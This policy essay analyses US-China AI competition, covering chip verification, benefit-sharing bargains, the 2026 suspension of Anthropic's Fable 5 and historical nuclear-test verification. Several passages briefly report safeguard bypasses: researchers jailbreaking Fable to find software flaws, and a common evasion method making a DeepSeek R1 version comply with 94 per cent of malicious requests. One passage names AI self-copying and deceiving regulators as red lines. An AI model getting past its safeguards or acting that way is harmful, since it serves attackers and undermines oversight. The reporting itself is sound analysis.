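Rivals are more likely to trust a verification device if their own engineers helped design it. Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider verification research one of the more promising subjects for co-operation between the United States and China. Joint research would also make it easier to build devices that work with both countries' hardware. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped later arms-control negotiations.

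Research on ways to prove how much computing a training run used gives away less than joint work on evaluations, because it would do little to improve anyone's models. It still carries some risk, since engineers may need to know a good deal about how a rival's chips work to build a monitor for them. Devices that work with any chip would reduce this risk, because neither side would have to reveal its designs. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is an attempt at such a device.

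Joint work would also give each side a chance to plant a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues worry that a state could use one to appear compliant while breaking the rules. A backdoor in a sensor could also let the verifying state sabotage a data centre or spy on it, for example by stealing a model. Both sides would then have reason to fear the same device.

Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing the tools in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. The rewards would have to be much larger than they are now. Chip companies rarely offer more than $100,000 even for a critical flaw, while a government might pay far more to keep one secret. Baker and colleagues add that both states should use identical devices, keep them as simple as possible, oversee their manufacture, and take some apart at random to compare them with the published design.

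Publishing the design would not prove that a factory had followed it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. The two countries could avoid some of this difficulty by starting with equipment such as cameras, seals and optical splitters, which is easier to inspect than an advanced chip. They could test it first in a small data centre that held nothing secret, and invite each other's best hackers to try to defeat it.

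## Can a promise to share the gains from AI be made believable?

Inspections can show a rival that it is not about to lose the race, but they do not make losing less frightening. A leading state might try to reduce that fear by promising other countries a share of what its AI produces. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a laggard that expects to benefit from the leader's success has less reason to cut corners on safety. If AI made the world many times richer, there would be plenty to share, and rivals would seem to have less to fight over. But the state that controls the AI could stop sharing once it no longer needed other countries' goodwill, and wealth alone does not protect a country from a much stronger one.

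### Richer but less safe

Political scientists distinguish absolute gains, which compare what a state has with what it had before, from relative gains, which compare its improvement with that of other states. In 1988 Joseph Grieco argued that governments care about both, because a partner that gains more today may use the advantage against them later. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

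$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how much it minds the gap. Grieco expected k to be higher between old enemies than between old allies.

Suppose the world produces 100, of which the leader has 60 and its rival 40. The leader promises the rival 200 once AI has raised world output to 1,000. The rival would be five times richer, but its share would fall from 40 to 20 per cent. In Grieco's formula, where k is how much the rival minds the gap, its satisfaction changes from 40 − 20k to 200 − 600k, so it prefers the deal only if k is below about 0.28. If k were higher, the rival would turn down the 200 even if it were certain to get it.

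Refusing makes sense only if the rival can stop the leader from building the AI, for example by sabotage. If the leader builds it anyway and keeps all the growth, the rival will end up with 40 out of 1,000, which is both a smaller amount and a smaller share than the deal offers. A weak country may therefore accept an offer that a country able to stop the project would refuse.

Duncan Snidal pointed out in 1991 that relative gains matter most when there are only two states. When there are more, a state that loses ground to one partner can make up for it with gains against others, and a state that refuses every unequal deal falls behind those that accept them. This is discouraging for the United States and China, which are close to the two-state case at the frontier of AI. It also suggests that third countries will be easier to satisfy than either of them.

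Robert Powell, who also modelled preventive war, argued in the same year that relative gains can matter even to states that want only to be better off, because they may fear that a stronger partner will take what they have. Relative losses then matter when war would do little enough damage to be a real option, and hardly at all when it would ruin everyone.

In the example, suppose a war would destroy a fifth of output and the winner would take the remaining 800. If a country's chance of winning matched its share of output, the rival would have a one-in-five chance, so fighting would be worth 160 to it on average. A leader that tried to leave it with much less would risk a war. Since 160 is four times what the rival started with, it could be better off even with half its original share. It would be worse off than before only if its chance of winning fell below 5 per cent, which could happen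 if a lead in AI defeated nuclear deterrence. A rival that trusts its deterrent can therefore accept a smaller share of a richer world, but no plausible amount of money would compensate a rival that expected to lose its deterrent.

### How much trust the promise needs

Now suppose the rival cares only about its own income but doubts the promise, and that a broken promise would leave it with nothing. If p is the chance that the leader keeps its word, the rival gains on average when

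$$200p > 40, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.2$$

At 21 per cent, the rival would be accepting a 79 per cent chance of losing everything, and few governments would judge a risk to their country's survival by its average outcome. Suppose instead that a broken promise would leave the rival with 4, a tenth of what it has now, and that the rival gives equal weight to every doubling or halving of its income. It would then need to be about 59 per cent sure that the promise would be kept.

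Paying part of the 200 in advance lowers the threshold. If the rival receives an amount F that the leader can never recover, it gains on average when

$$p > \frac{40 - F}{200 - F}$$

If the leader pays 20 in advance, the required trust falls from 20 to 11 per cent. If it pays 40, the required trust falls to zero, because the rival cannot end up poorer than it began. But the leader produces only 60 before its AI pays off, so an advance of 40 would take two-thirds of its output. It could afford to be that generous only after its AI pays off, when it would have less need to be.

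### Pledges of future wealth

Eric Drexler bases his hope that states will share the gains from AI on how large those gains could be. He calls his idea "Paretotopian" goal alignment, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes the idea as embracing objectives that benefit every party without requiring any to sacrifice a core interest. Drexler says that even competition for resources is not really zero-sum.

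The numbers in the example support Drexler up to a point. A state with 40 of the world's 100 units of income could at most multiply its income by two and a half by conquering the world, while tenfold growth would multiply it by ten if the state kept its share. That is a good argument against gambling on victory, but it leaves open how the states would divide the growth, and Drexler names no payment and nobody to guarantee one. Another difficulty is that he expects enormous productive capacity to come before the large-scale deployment of verifiably defensive weapons, so there could be a period in which the leader was already very rich and its rivals were not yet secure.

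*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, is more specific about payment. An AI company would sign a binding pledge to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large relative to world output. It would sign early, when such profits were still unlikely and the pledge cost little. If a company promised half of any profits above 1 per cent of world output, and world output were 1,000, a profit of 50 would require it to pay 20. This is a tenth of what the rival in the example was promised, and it would have to benefit everyone, since the clause was meant to help humanity rather than reassure a particular government.

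A contract of this kind binds the company but not the state it operates in. The American government could tax the profits first, take over the company, or forbid payments to an adversary. Beijing would therefore have to trust both Washington and the company for years, because no money is due until the profits arrive.

Strategic benefit sharing is more openly a trade, in which the leading state offers benefits in return for something it wants, such as another country's agreement to follow safety rules or slow its AI programme. It might offer money, power stations, supervised use of its best models, defences against cyber attack or engineered diseases, or a place in the meetings that decide how to test new systems. Advocates distinguish this from power sharing, which would include handing over model weights or giving other governments a veto over how the leader uses its most advanced AI.

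Benefits that leave the balance of power alone are the easiest to give, but they reassure a rival least. A small country might slow its AI development in exchange for hospitals and cheap electricity. But if China slowed down, it would give up its best protection against American dominance, and it would probably ask for some control over the AI itself. The offer could also backfire if countries sped up their AI programmes to have something to bargain with, or took a very generous offer as a sign that the leader expected AI to be decisive.

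### Technology in exchange for restraint

States have made one large bargain of this kind, over nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed that a treaty should stop the bomb from spreading to more countries. As Stafford and Trager recount in their 2022 draft, many countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between themselves and those that had it. The superpowers began to revise their text in the second half of 1967 and added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. The United Nations General Assembly approved the revised text in June 1968. Countries without the bomb would accept inspections and receive help with reactors, and in time with safety and security too.

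About 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager credit the treaty with part of this, along with the protection that alliances offer, and name Egypt and Ukraine among the countries that civilian assistance helped persuade to forgo nuclear weapons. But Ukraine's experience shows the risk of such bargains. In the 1990s it sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia, a step it could not reverse, in return for assurances about its borders that Russia could break at any time. Russia broke them in 2014 by seizing Crimea.

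The help also carried a risk. Stafford and Trager cite several studies which found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek the bomb and to acquire it. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most suppliers began to insist that recipients join non-proliferation agreements first.

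Stafford and Trager use a model to explain why a leader might do better to offer the laggard technology than money. Two states advance one discovery at a time, and at some unknown point a discovery produces "transformative AI", which brings the winner a lasting benefit and the loser lasting harm. Research also causes accidents that harm both. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one. If the leader has made ten discoveries and the laggard has made eight, the leader's eleventh brings the laggard its ninth, and the gap stays at two. The laggard could resume the race at any moment from only two discoveries behind, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.

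Paying the laggard money gives the leader no such reason, because the gap widens while the laggard stands still. Suppose the leader would stop paying once it was five steps ahead and had nothing more to fear. When the gap reaches four, the laggard knows that the payments are about to end, and resumes racing while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this and stops paying at four. The laggard then has reason to leave at three, and so on back to the start, so they never make the deal. Stafford and Trager find that this happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably far away. If ordinary discoveries are slow, the laggard can expect many years of payments, and the deal may hold. In some cases, offering money can sustain a deal when offering technology cannot.

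The bargain does not require either side to see everything. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret but may still prefer to comply if the decisive discovery is distant or accidents would do serious harm. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over technology on a fixed schedule. If the leader misses a delivery, the laggard cannot tell whether it is cheating or has found nothing new.

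The range of gaps at which both sides accept the bargain can be very narrow. In one of Stafford and Trager's calculations, it works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. When Stafford and Trager make losing the race less damaging, the leader refuses to share at any gap because it has too little to fear from a race.

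This bargain suits AI better than a promise of cash, but the leader never hands over the last discovery. The laggard agrees from the start to lose, and the game ends when it loses. The model explains how two states might avoid a dangerous race, but not why the winner would treat the loser well afterwards. The nuclear treaty did not settle this either. Countries without the bomb had to coexist with countries that had it, and many of them relied on a superpower's protection.

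### One laboratory for two countries

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a shared laboratory so that neither country wins the AI race. The two governments would merge a leading company from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and put their public AI investment into the merged laboratory. It would develop one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The countries would also split inference compute, the capacity that runs finished models, roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times fewer chips could run 10,000 times fewer copies of the model.

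Goldstein and Salib argue that disarmament suited nuclear weapons better than it suits AI. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools, but one that gives up frontier AI also gives up new medicines and faster growth. Unlike missiles, software can be copied, so one country can give another a copy and keep its own. If both always have the best model, neither can use it to dominate the other. A promise to share would not be enough, because either country could keep a better model secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore argue that the joint laboratory has to be the best in the world, with the strongest researchers and the most computing power.

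Only this proposal would keep the two countries' power roughly equal, so only it fully meets Grieco's objection. It would also require the largest concession from the United States, which would have to give up a lead of six or seven months and a much larger advantage in chips. Goldstein and Salib do not say where the laboratory would be or what would happen if one government withdrew. If the computers were in Nevada, the United States could seize them. If each country held its own copy of the weights and its own chips, either could withdraw and carry on alone. Each country would also need to be sure that the other had no better laboratory elsewhere, which brings back the difficulties of finding hidden chips.

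| Proposal | What the other state receives | When | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paretotopian goal alignment | A place in a much richer world | As AI raises output | Whoever controls the AI |
| Windfall Clause | Part of a company's profits | After profits become enormous | The company's government, before payment |
| Strategic benefit sharing | Money, use of models, defensive technology | In stages | The provider, except for what it has already handed over |
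| Technology for restraint | Older discoveries | After each new discovery | The provider, but only for future transfers |
| Joint laboratory | The best model and about half the inference compute | Continuously | Whoever holds the computers |
| Released model weights | A complete model | On release | Nobody, though the developer can keep the next one |

### Nineteen days in June

The easiest way to share AI is to let foreigners use a model while it stays on the owner's computers. In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it can end such access. On Tuesday the 9th, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version of the same new model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. that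 Friday and barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in saying so, but the government did lift the controls on 30 June after Anthropic trained a new filter, and Fable returned the next day.

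Some customers got access back sooner than others. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to "certain trusted partners". The first were American organisations. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the export-control order as legally novel because the department had not treated the use of a model as an export before. The US government issued the order in a letter to one company, without first passing a law or giving other governments a chance to object.

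The episode broke no promise, because nobody had promised foreigners permanent access. The government was responding to a security fear, and in practice its order cut off Americans too. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, calls European alarm overblown. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies has better tools than ordering the country's most profitable companies to stop serving their customers. He is probably right about the present. But this protection depends on America's need for the revenue, which would shrink if AI made the country vastly richer.

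In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain among friendly countries. Reiners reports that the EU official who went to Washington to sign made guaranteed access to advanced chips and models his first request, and returned without even an informal assurance. If an ally joining an American scheme could not get such a guarantee, China has little reason to expect one.

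European researchers drew different conclusions. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes some who want Europe to build its own frontier models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. This is a form of tying hands, since Washington would suffer economically if it switched off a model. It may suit the European Union, which has a large market and makes the lithography machines that chip factories need, but smaller countries have less to threaten with.

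In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader can let a laggard use its technology without showing it how the technology works, instead of paying it cash. This would let the gap between them grow much as cash payments would. Each year, a country that gave up its own research in exchange for access would find it harder to start again, and the leader would have less reason to keep providing that access.

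### Transfers that nobody can recall

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot switch the model off later. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the model through a trade war or a change of president, which is a large part of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models in Europe. Reiners thinks that Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi may prove irresistible there, even as European governments grow more suspicious of Chinese technology. These models are cheaper to run than American ones, and he considers them comparable in performance.

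Released weights cannot be recalled, but a country that receives them may still depend on later releases. If frontier models keep improving at their recent rate, a country that relies on released weights will fall behind soon after the releases stop. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder's article that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep publishing their weights. The recipient also needs chips to run the models, and most countries have to buy those from abroad.

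The main objection to such transfers is that they spread dangerous abilities and arm the rival. Fable and Mythos illustrate both dangers. Anthropic says that they share an underlying model, and that Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was safe enough for the public largely because of separate filters that examine each exchange, together with monitoring and a rule that Anthropic keep customers' data for 30 days. None of these safeguards would bind someone who had the weights on their own computer. If the United States gave China those weights as proof of good faith, Chinese agencies could use the model against American networks, and so could anyone who stole a copy.

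The same features that reassure the recipient therefore worry the giver. A leader that can withdraw a model can stop its misuse, but can also threaten withdrawal to pressure the recipient. Even supervised access cannot be fully revoked, since the distillation campaigns suggest that users can copy much of a model's ability from its answers.

Some transfers avoid the worst of this. A leader could give away the design of a vaccine or a cheaper solar panel that its AI had helped to invent, and nobody could take the knowledge back or do much harm with it. It could also release narrow models, such as ones that forecast floods, or general models that are a generation or two old. A year-old model might be very valuable to a country with no AI industry, but China is only six or seven months behind, so it would learn little from such a model and would be no safer for having it. Such gifts can make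 a leader look generous and would reduce the harm to poorer countries if it broke its promise, but they do not change the balance between the two leading powers.

### What Washington and Beijing offer

The official American offer consists mainly of sales. The Commerce Department launched its American AI Exports Program in October 2025 and has since renamed it after "super intelligence" (SI). The program assembles packages of hardware, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* that on 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 groups of companies allowed to sell complete packages, and that they will get priority for export licences and help in finding federal finance. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), Washington agreed in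 the same month to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips.

Chips already in Qatar are harder to withdraw than an account with Anthropic, though their owners still depend on American companies for replacements. The American government also restricts the exports it promotes. According to IT之家, the November rules on overseas data centres also extended licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so the same department might both promote chips to a buyer in Jakarta and require a licence for them.

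American officials describe the programme as a contest with China. "This is a race America has to win," Assistant Commerce Secretary David Fogel told Congress in July (IANS, *US steps up AI, minerals race against China*). The programme is also meant to keep American technology from helping China modernise its military. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, complain that the administration risks approving deals that companies would have made anyway, and want it to use the programme as a tool of statecraft. That might make the programme more effective, but it would also confirm the suspicion that access comes with political conditions.

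Beijing presents its offer as help for poorer countries. It sponsored a resolution on building AI capacity that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in July 2024. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for co-operation on AI and said China was willing to share its experience and products, especially with developing countries. The offer has some substance because Chinese companies release open weights, which governments can download without owing Beijing anything further. But the companies do this for their own commercial reasons, and China has made no binding promise that they will continue.

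Each government sees the other's generosity as a bid for control. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argued that countries unable to buy American technology would turn to America's rivals. By that reasoning, every Chinese model used abroad is a loss for the United States. Li warned in 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The American programme looks to Beijing like an attempt to bring that about, since it is open to friendly buyers and designed to keep China out.

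Neither offer is made to the rival. Washington came closest to making such an offer in 2025, when it relaxed its controls on sales of Nvidia chips to China. According to Reiners, the reasoning was that cutting China off would only hand the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. That argument gave Chinese officials who heard it good reason to buy Nvidia's chips while they were on sale and to keep paying for Huawei's.

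## Do researchers and companies correct or inflate national stories about the rival?

American officials have justified both withholding chips from China and selling them by saying that China is racing the United States to build AI that will give the winner lasting dominance. Executives, think-tank analysts and academics helped shape this story. They supply much of what each government believes about the other, and many of them have money or influence at stake.

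### A story that can make itself true

In 2017 China announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and talk of a race spread in the West. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated such talk as a danger separate from an actual race. They worried that developers would neglect safety and that conflict would become more likely.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports his view that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States built and promoted the story almost entirely by themselves.

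The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues can show how a false story might come true. With one set of invented payoffs, a country should keep to a normal pace of AI development only if it is at least 64 per cent sure that its rival is doing the same. Suppose that the United States and China are both going at a normal pace, and each is 80 per cent sure that the other is. American companies then tell Washington that China is racing. US confidence falls to 50 per cent, so the United States speeds up. China sees the new data centres, loses its own confidence and speeds up too. The companies' story is now true, and a scholar who tried to correct it would be too late. But if the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, they would race whatever they believed, so the story would make no difference.

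The story can also undermine people in the rival country who favour caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, she recalls a Chinese participant saying that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

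Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that officials within one country may disagree about what they are competing for. Some expect superintelligence and permanent supremacy, while others think that is a fantasy and want to stay ahead in an ordinary but important technology. Both groups may support some of the same measures. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held very different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could do.

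### Is Beijing racing for dominance?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that China's leaders had not made AGI a national goal. The government was instead promoting the use of AI throughout the economy, partly to reduce China's dependence on cheap exports. In their view, the real race to AGI was between American companies.

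Transformer adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a goal to reach first. A government could leave a secret aim out of its published plans, but it would be harder to hide a national project that gathered computing power from many companies. Transformer reports no concerted effort of that kind.

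These critics are less independent of each other than they may seem. Ó hÉigeartaigh is an author of the Wire China article and helped write the forthcoming paper on which Transformer's article is largely based. Others have attacked the story on different grounds. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology, which is a claim about what is possible rather than what Beijing wants.

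Anthropic's policy essay *2028*, published in May 2026, presents the rivalry as real and serious, though it concedes that "race" is a misleading word because there may be no moment at which one side has conclusively won. It reports that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with American forces and then overtake them, and the armed forces have used DeepSeek's models to co-ordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Patricia Kim also calls the rivalry "real and consequential". Her colleague Ryan Hass rejects the idea of a race with a winner, but says that China will not passively accept second place.

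This is good evidence that China competes hard in AI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do not deny, but not that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence first to dominate everyone else. Still, the critics' case is only partly reassuring. A Chinese company could use similar methods to reach superintelligence some months after an American one, regardless of the five-year plan. The Chinese government would then have to decide what to do with it, and its current lack of interest in AGI is a poor guide to that decision. Its interest may also be growing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

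### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the 1980s private scientists tried to settle a similar argument, about whether the Soviet Union was cheating on a nuclear treaty. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty for 16 years, but both governments said they were keeping to it. The US government also said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, and that the United States needed better ways to check.

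To estimate the size of a distant explosion, seismologists average the strength of its waves at many stations. This gives a magnitude M, which they convert into a yield of q kilotons using

$$M = A + B \log_{10} q + b$$

A and B come from past tests of known size. The last term, b, allows for the rock beneath the test site. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the rock under the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs less. The same bomb therefore looks bigger if it goes off in Kazakhstan. Anyone who applies the Nevada formula there without the correction gets an estimate of

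$$\hat{q} = q \times 10^{\,b/B}$$

The Americans found out how large the error could be in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot in Alaska. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield. With an error of that size, a legal Soviet test of 41 kilotons would have looked like a violation.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed mistakes of this kind for false accusations of Soviet cheating. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, reported that a few Soviet tests still seemed to exceed 150 kilotons after the best available correction, but by no more than the usual scatter in such measurements. The treaty excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

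The two governments had planned to exchange data that would have helped with the correction, including the true yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area. But the exchange was to take place only on ratification, which Washington was not seeking, so it did not happen until June 1988. For 12 years, American officials who doubted the measurements lacked data that would have improved them.

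On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, reached its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Each country would have three seismic stations around its main test site, with scientists from both taking part. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the project was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, and to improve estimates of yields. The Los Angeles Times (1986) called the Soviet permission unprecedented. It reported a leading Soviet scientist as saying that Moscow wanted to convince sceptics that monitoring stations inside the country could verify a ban.

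By late summer the Americans were running instruments at three places around Semipalatinsk. They planned to replace these with better instruments, in boreholes about 90 metres deep, that could detect an explosion of a few tons, tens of thousands of times smaller than the treaty allowed. At first they had no Soviet nuclear tests to record, because Moscow had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to check how well the stations worked.

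The Reagan administration set a condition on the American half of the exchange. Soviet seismologists could visit the proposed sites near Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device for measuring the yield of large explosions. The Soviet side replied that the seismologists were the wrong people for such a demonstration. NRDC had to choose the sites even though its Soviet partners would not see them.

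The project had some influence on Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC, which had an interest in taking the credit, says the vote passed because moderate members saw the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure just before Ronald Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland.

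The two governments then ran an experiment of their own. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help diplomats break the deadlock over verification. They arranged one nuclear explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, and both countries measured each on site. The second took place on 14 September 1988. In a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House declared that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use. The Senate finally approved the treaty, with extensive new verification rules, on 25 September 1990.

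The scientists had good evidence that the Soviet Union was probably keeping to the limit, and they had shown that Moscow would let American experts work beside its main test site, but policy changed only a little. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing new weapons, and delayed the treaty because they feared it would lead to a complete ban. When President Bush sent it to the Senate, he said that no further limits could be considered for an undefined period. The Semipalatinsk site closed in 1991, after an accidental release of radiation set off a protest movement in Kazakhstan. Congress temporarily halted American tests in 1992, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

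Paine worked for NRDC and van der Vink for a consortium of seismologists, so both had reason to take the scientists' side, but their explanation fits the long delay over the data exchange. In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko conclude more hopefully that private organisations can influence the international climate and do what politicians cannot. This is true of the access they won, though Gorbachev's change of policy may explain that access, as it may explain the inspections that Moscow accepted at Stockholm.

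The Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to act. This did not matter much, because the Americans could read their own instruments on Soviet soil.

### What scholars can find out now

Scholars who study the other country's AI rely mostly on documents. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 of them, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them line by line in the original and labelled each passage about a risk or a way of governing AI. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and discussed where their judgements differed. They found at least moderate agreement on every main category of risk except privacy, and strong agreement on the danger that users know too little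 about the systems they use.

This is a useful correction to the belief that Chinese officials do not care about AI risks, but it has quickly become dated. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the most important American ones was President Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. There were about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and the team did not formally measure how consistently its members applied the labels. It left out international declarations and chose texts that each country had written for readers at home. These are probably more candid than statements for foreigners, but a government that wants reliable chatbots might still want to dominate its rivals.

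Some of the Chinese documents came from a 2023 report by Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing. A group based there can reach Chinese companies and officials more easily than a foreigner can. It also has to maintain a working relationship with the authorities, so its reports are probably more reliable on Chinese safety research than on anything the government considers sensitive.

Direct conversation can correct mistakes that reading does not. In Track 2 dialogues, scholars, former officials and company staff from rival states meet without authority to negotiate. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held such talks on AI and security. The best evidence that these talks can work is R. David Edelman's account in the Brookings collection. He says that around 2020, serious defence officials in both capitals assumed the worst and suspected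 that the other country was about to put AI in or near the control of its nuclear weapons.

In November 2024 the two presidents publicly agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Edelman credits careful unofficial talks, which continued under both American parties while there was no formal contact, and the quiet official diplomacy that followed. Brookings runs such talks itself, so it has an interest in believing this. The order of events is at least consistent with his account. But the statement was easy to make, because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and it gave neither a way to check that the other was complying. Kim comments that implementation and verification will matter far more than rhetoric.

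The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from both countries. One meeting, at Ditchley in England, called for co-ordinated global action on AI risks. A later one in Beijing proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human help or deceiving regulators. The Chinese signatures give American officials reason to doubt the claim that nobody in China worries about losing control of AI. They are weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do, because the scientists' signatures do not commit the state.

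Chinese participants cannot say whatever they like, and foreigners may misread what they do say. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, explains that an idea is more likely to last in Chinese policy if its supporters can trace it to Chinese roots. They therefore often present foreign ideas in the Communist Party's language. For example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. An American who read only the Initiative might not have realized how willing Beijing was to join the Declaration.

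Both governments have made meetings harder. Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a list of organisations that face trade restrictions, and the international network of AI safety institutes did not include Chinese institutions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions reports that leading figures in Chinese AI had been warned not to visit the United States, in case American officials pressed them for secrets or detained them. Americans can also face political attacks for contact. According to Transformer, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 for appearing on a panel in Washington with two Chinese scientists. One critic headed the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group that opposes state laws on AI.

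American scholars today have much less access than the seismologists had in 1986. They can read a company's paper and question its author at a conference, but they cannot place an instrument in a Chinese data centre. They can show that the evidence for a Chinese bid for dominance is weak, but they cannot rule one out.

### DeepSeek and the safety pledges

In January 2025 the little-known Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best openly available models in the world, on the day that Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Anyone could now test how good a Chinese model was, which corrected the impression that China was far behind. But Americans disagreed about what R1's success meant.

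David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that R1 proved Trump right to revoke an order that had held back American companies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought it showed the limits of trying to hold back China's technology, since DeepSeek had built R1 under American restrictions. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw it as a reason for companies in both countries to agree on safety measures. In its 2026 essay, Anthropic said that Chinese models in general were close to American ones because of talent, gaps in the export controls and distillation, and concluded that Washington should tighten the controls. R1 could not settle this argument, because nobody can tell from a model's abilities how its government intends to use it.

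Outsiders could also test R1's safety. A US government centre found that when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, a later version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Publication can confirm a rival's fears as well as correct them. Such results give Chinese developers a reason to publish less, since a more secretive company would have avoided the embarrassment. Anthropic says that some of them are already withholding their best models.

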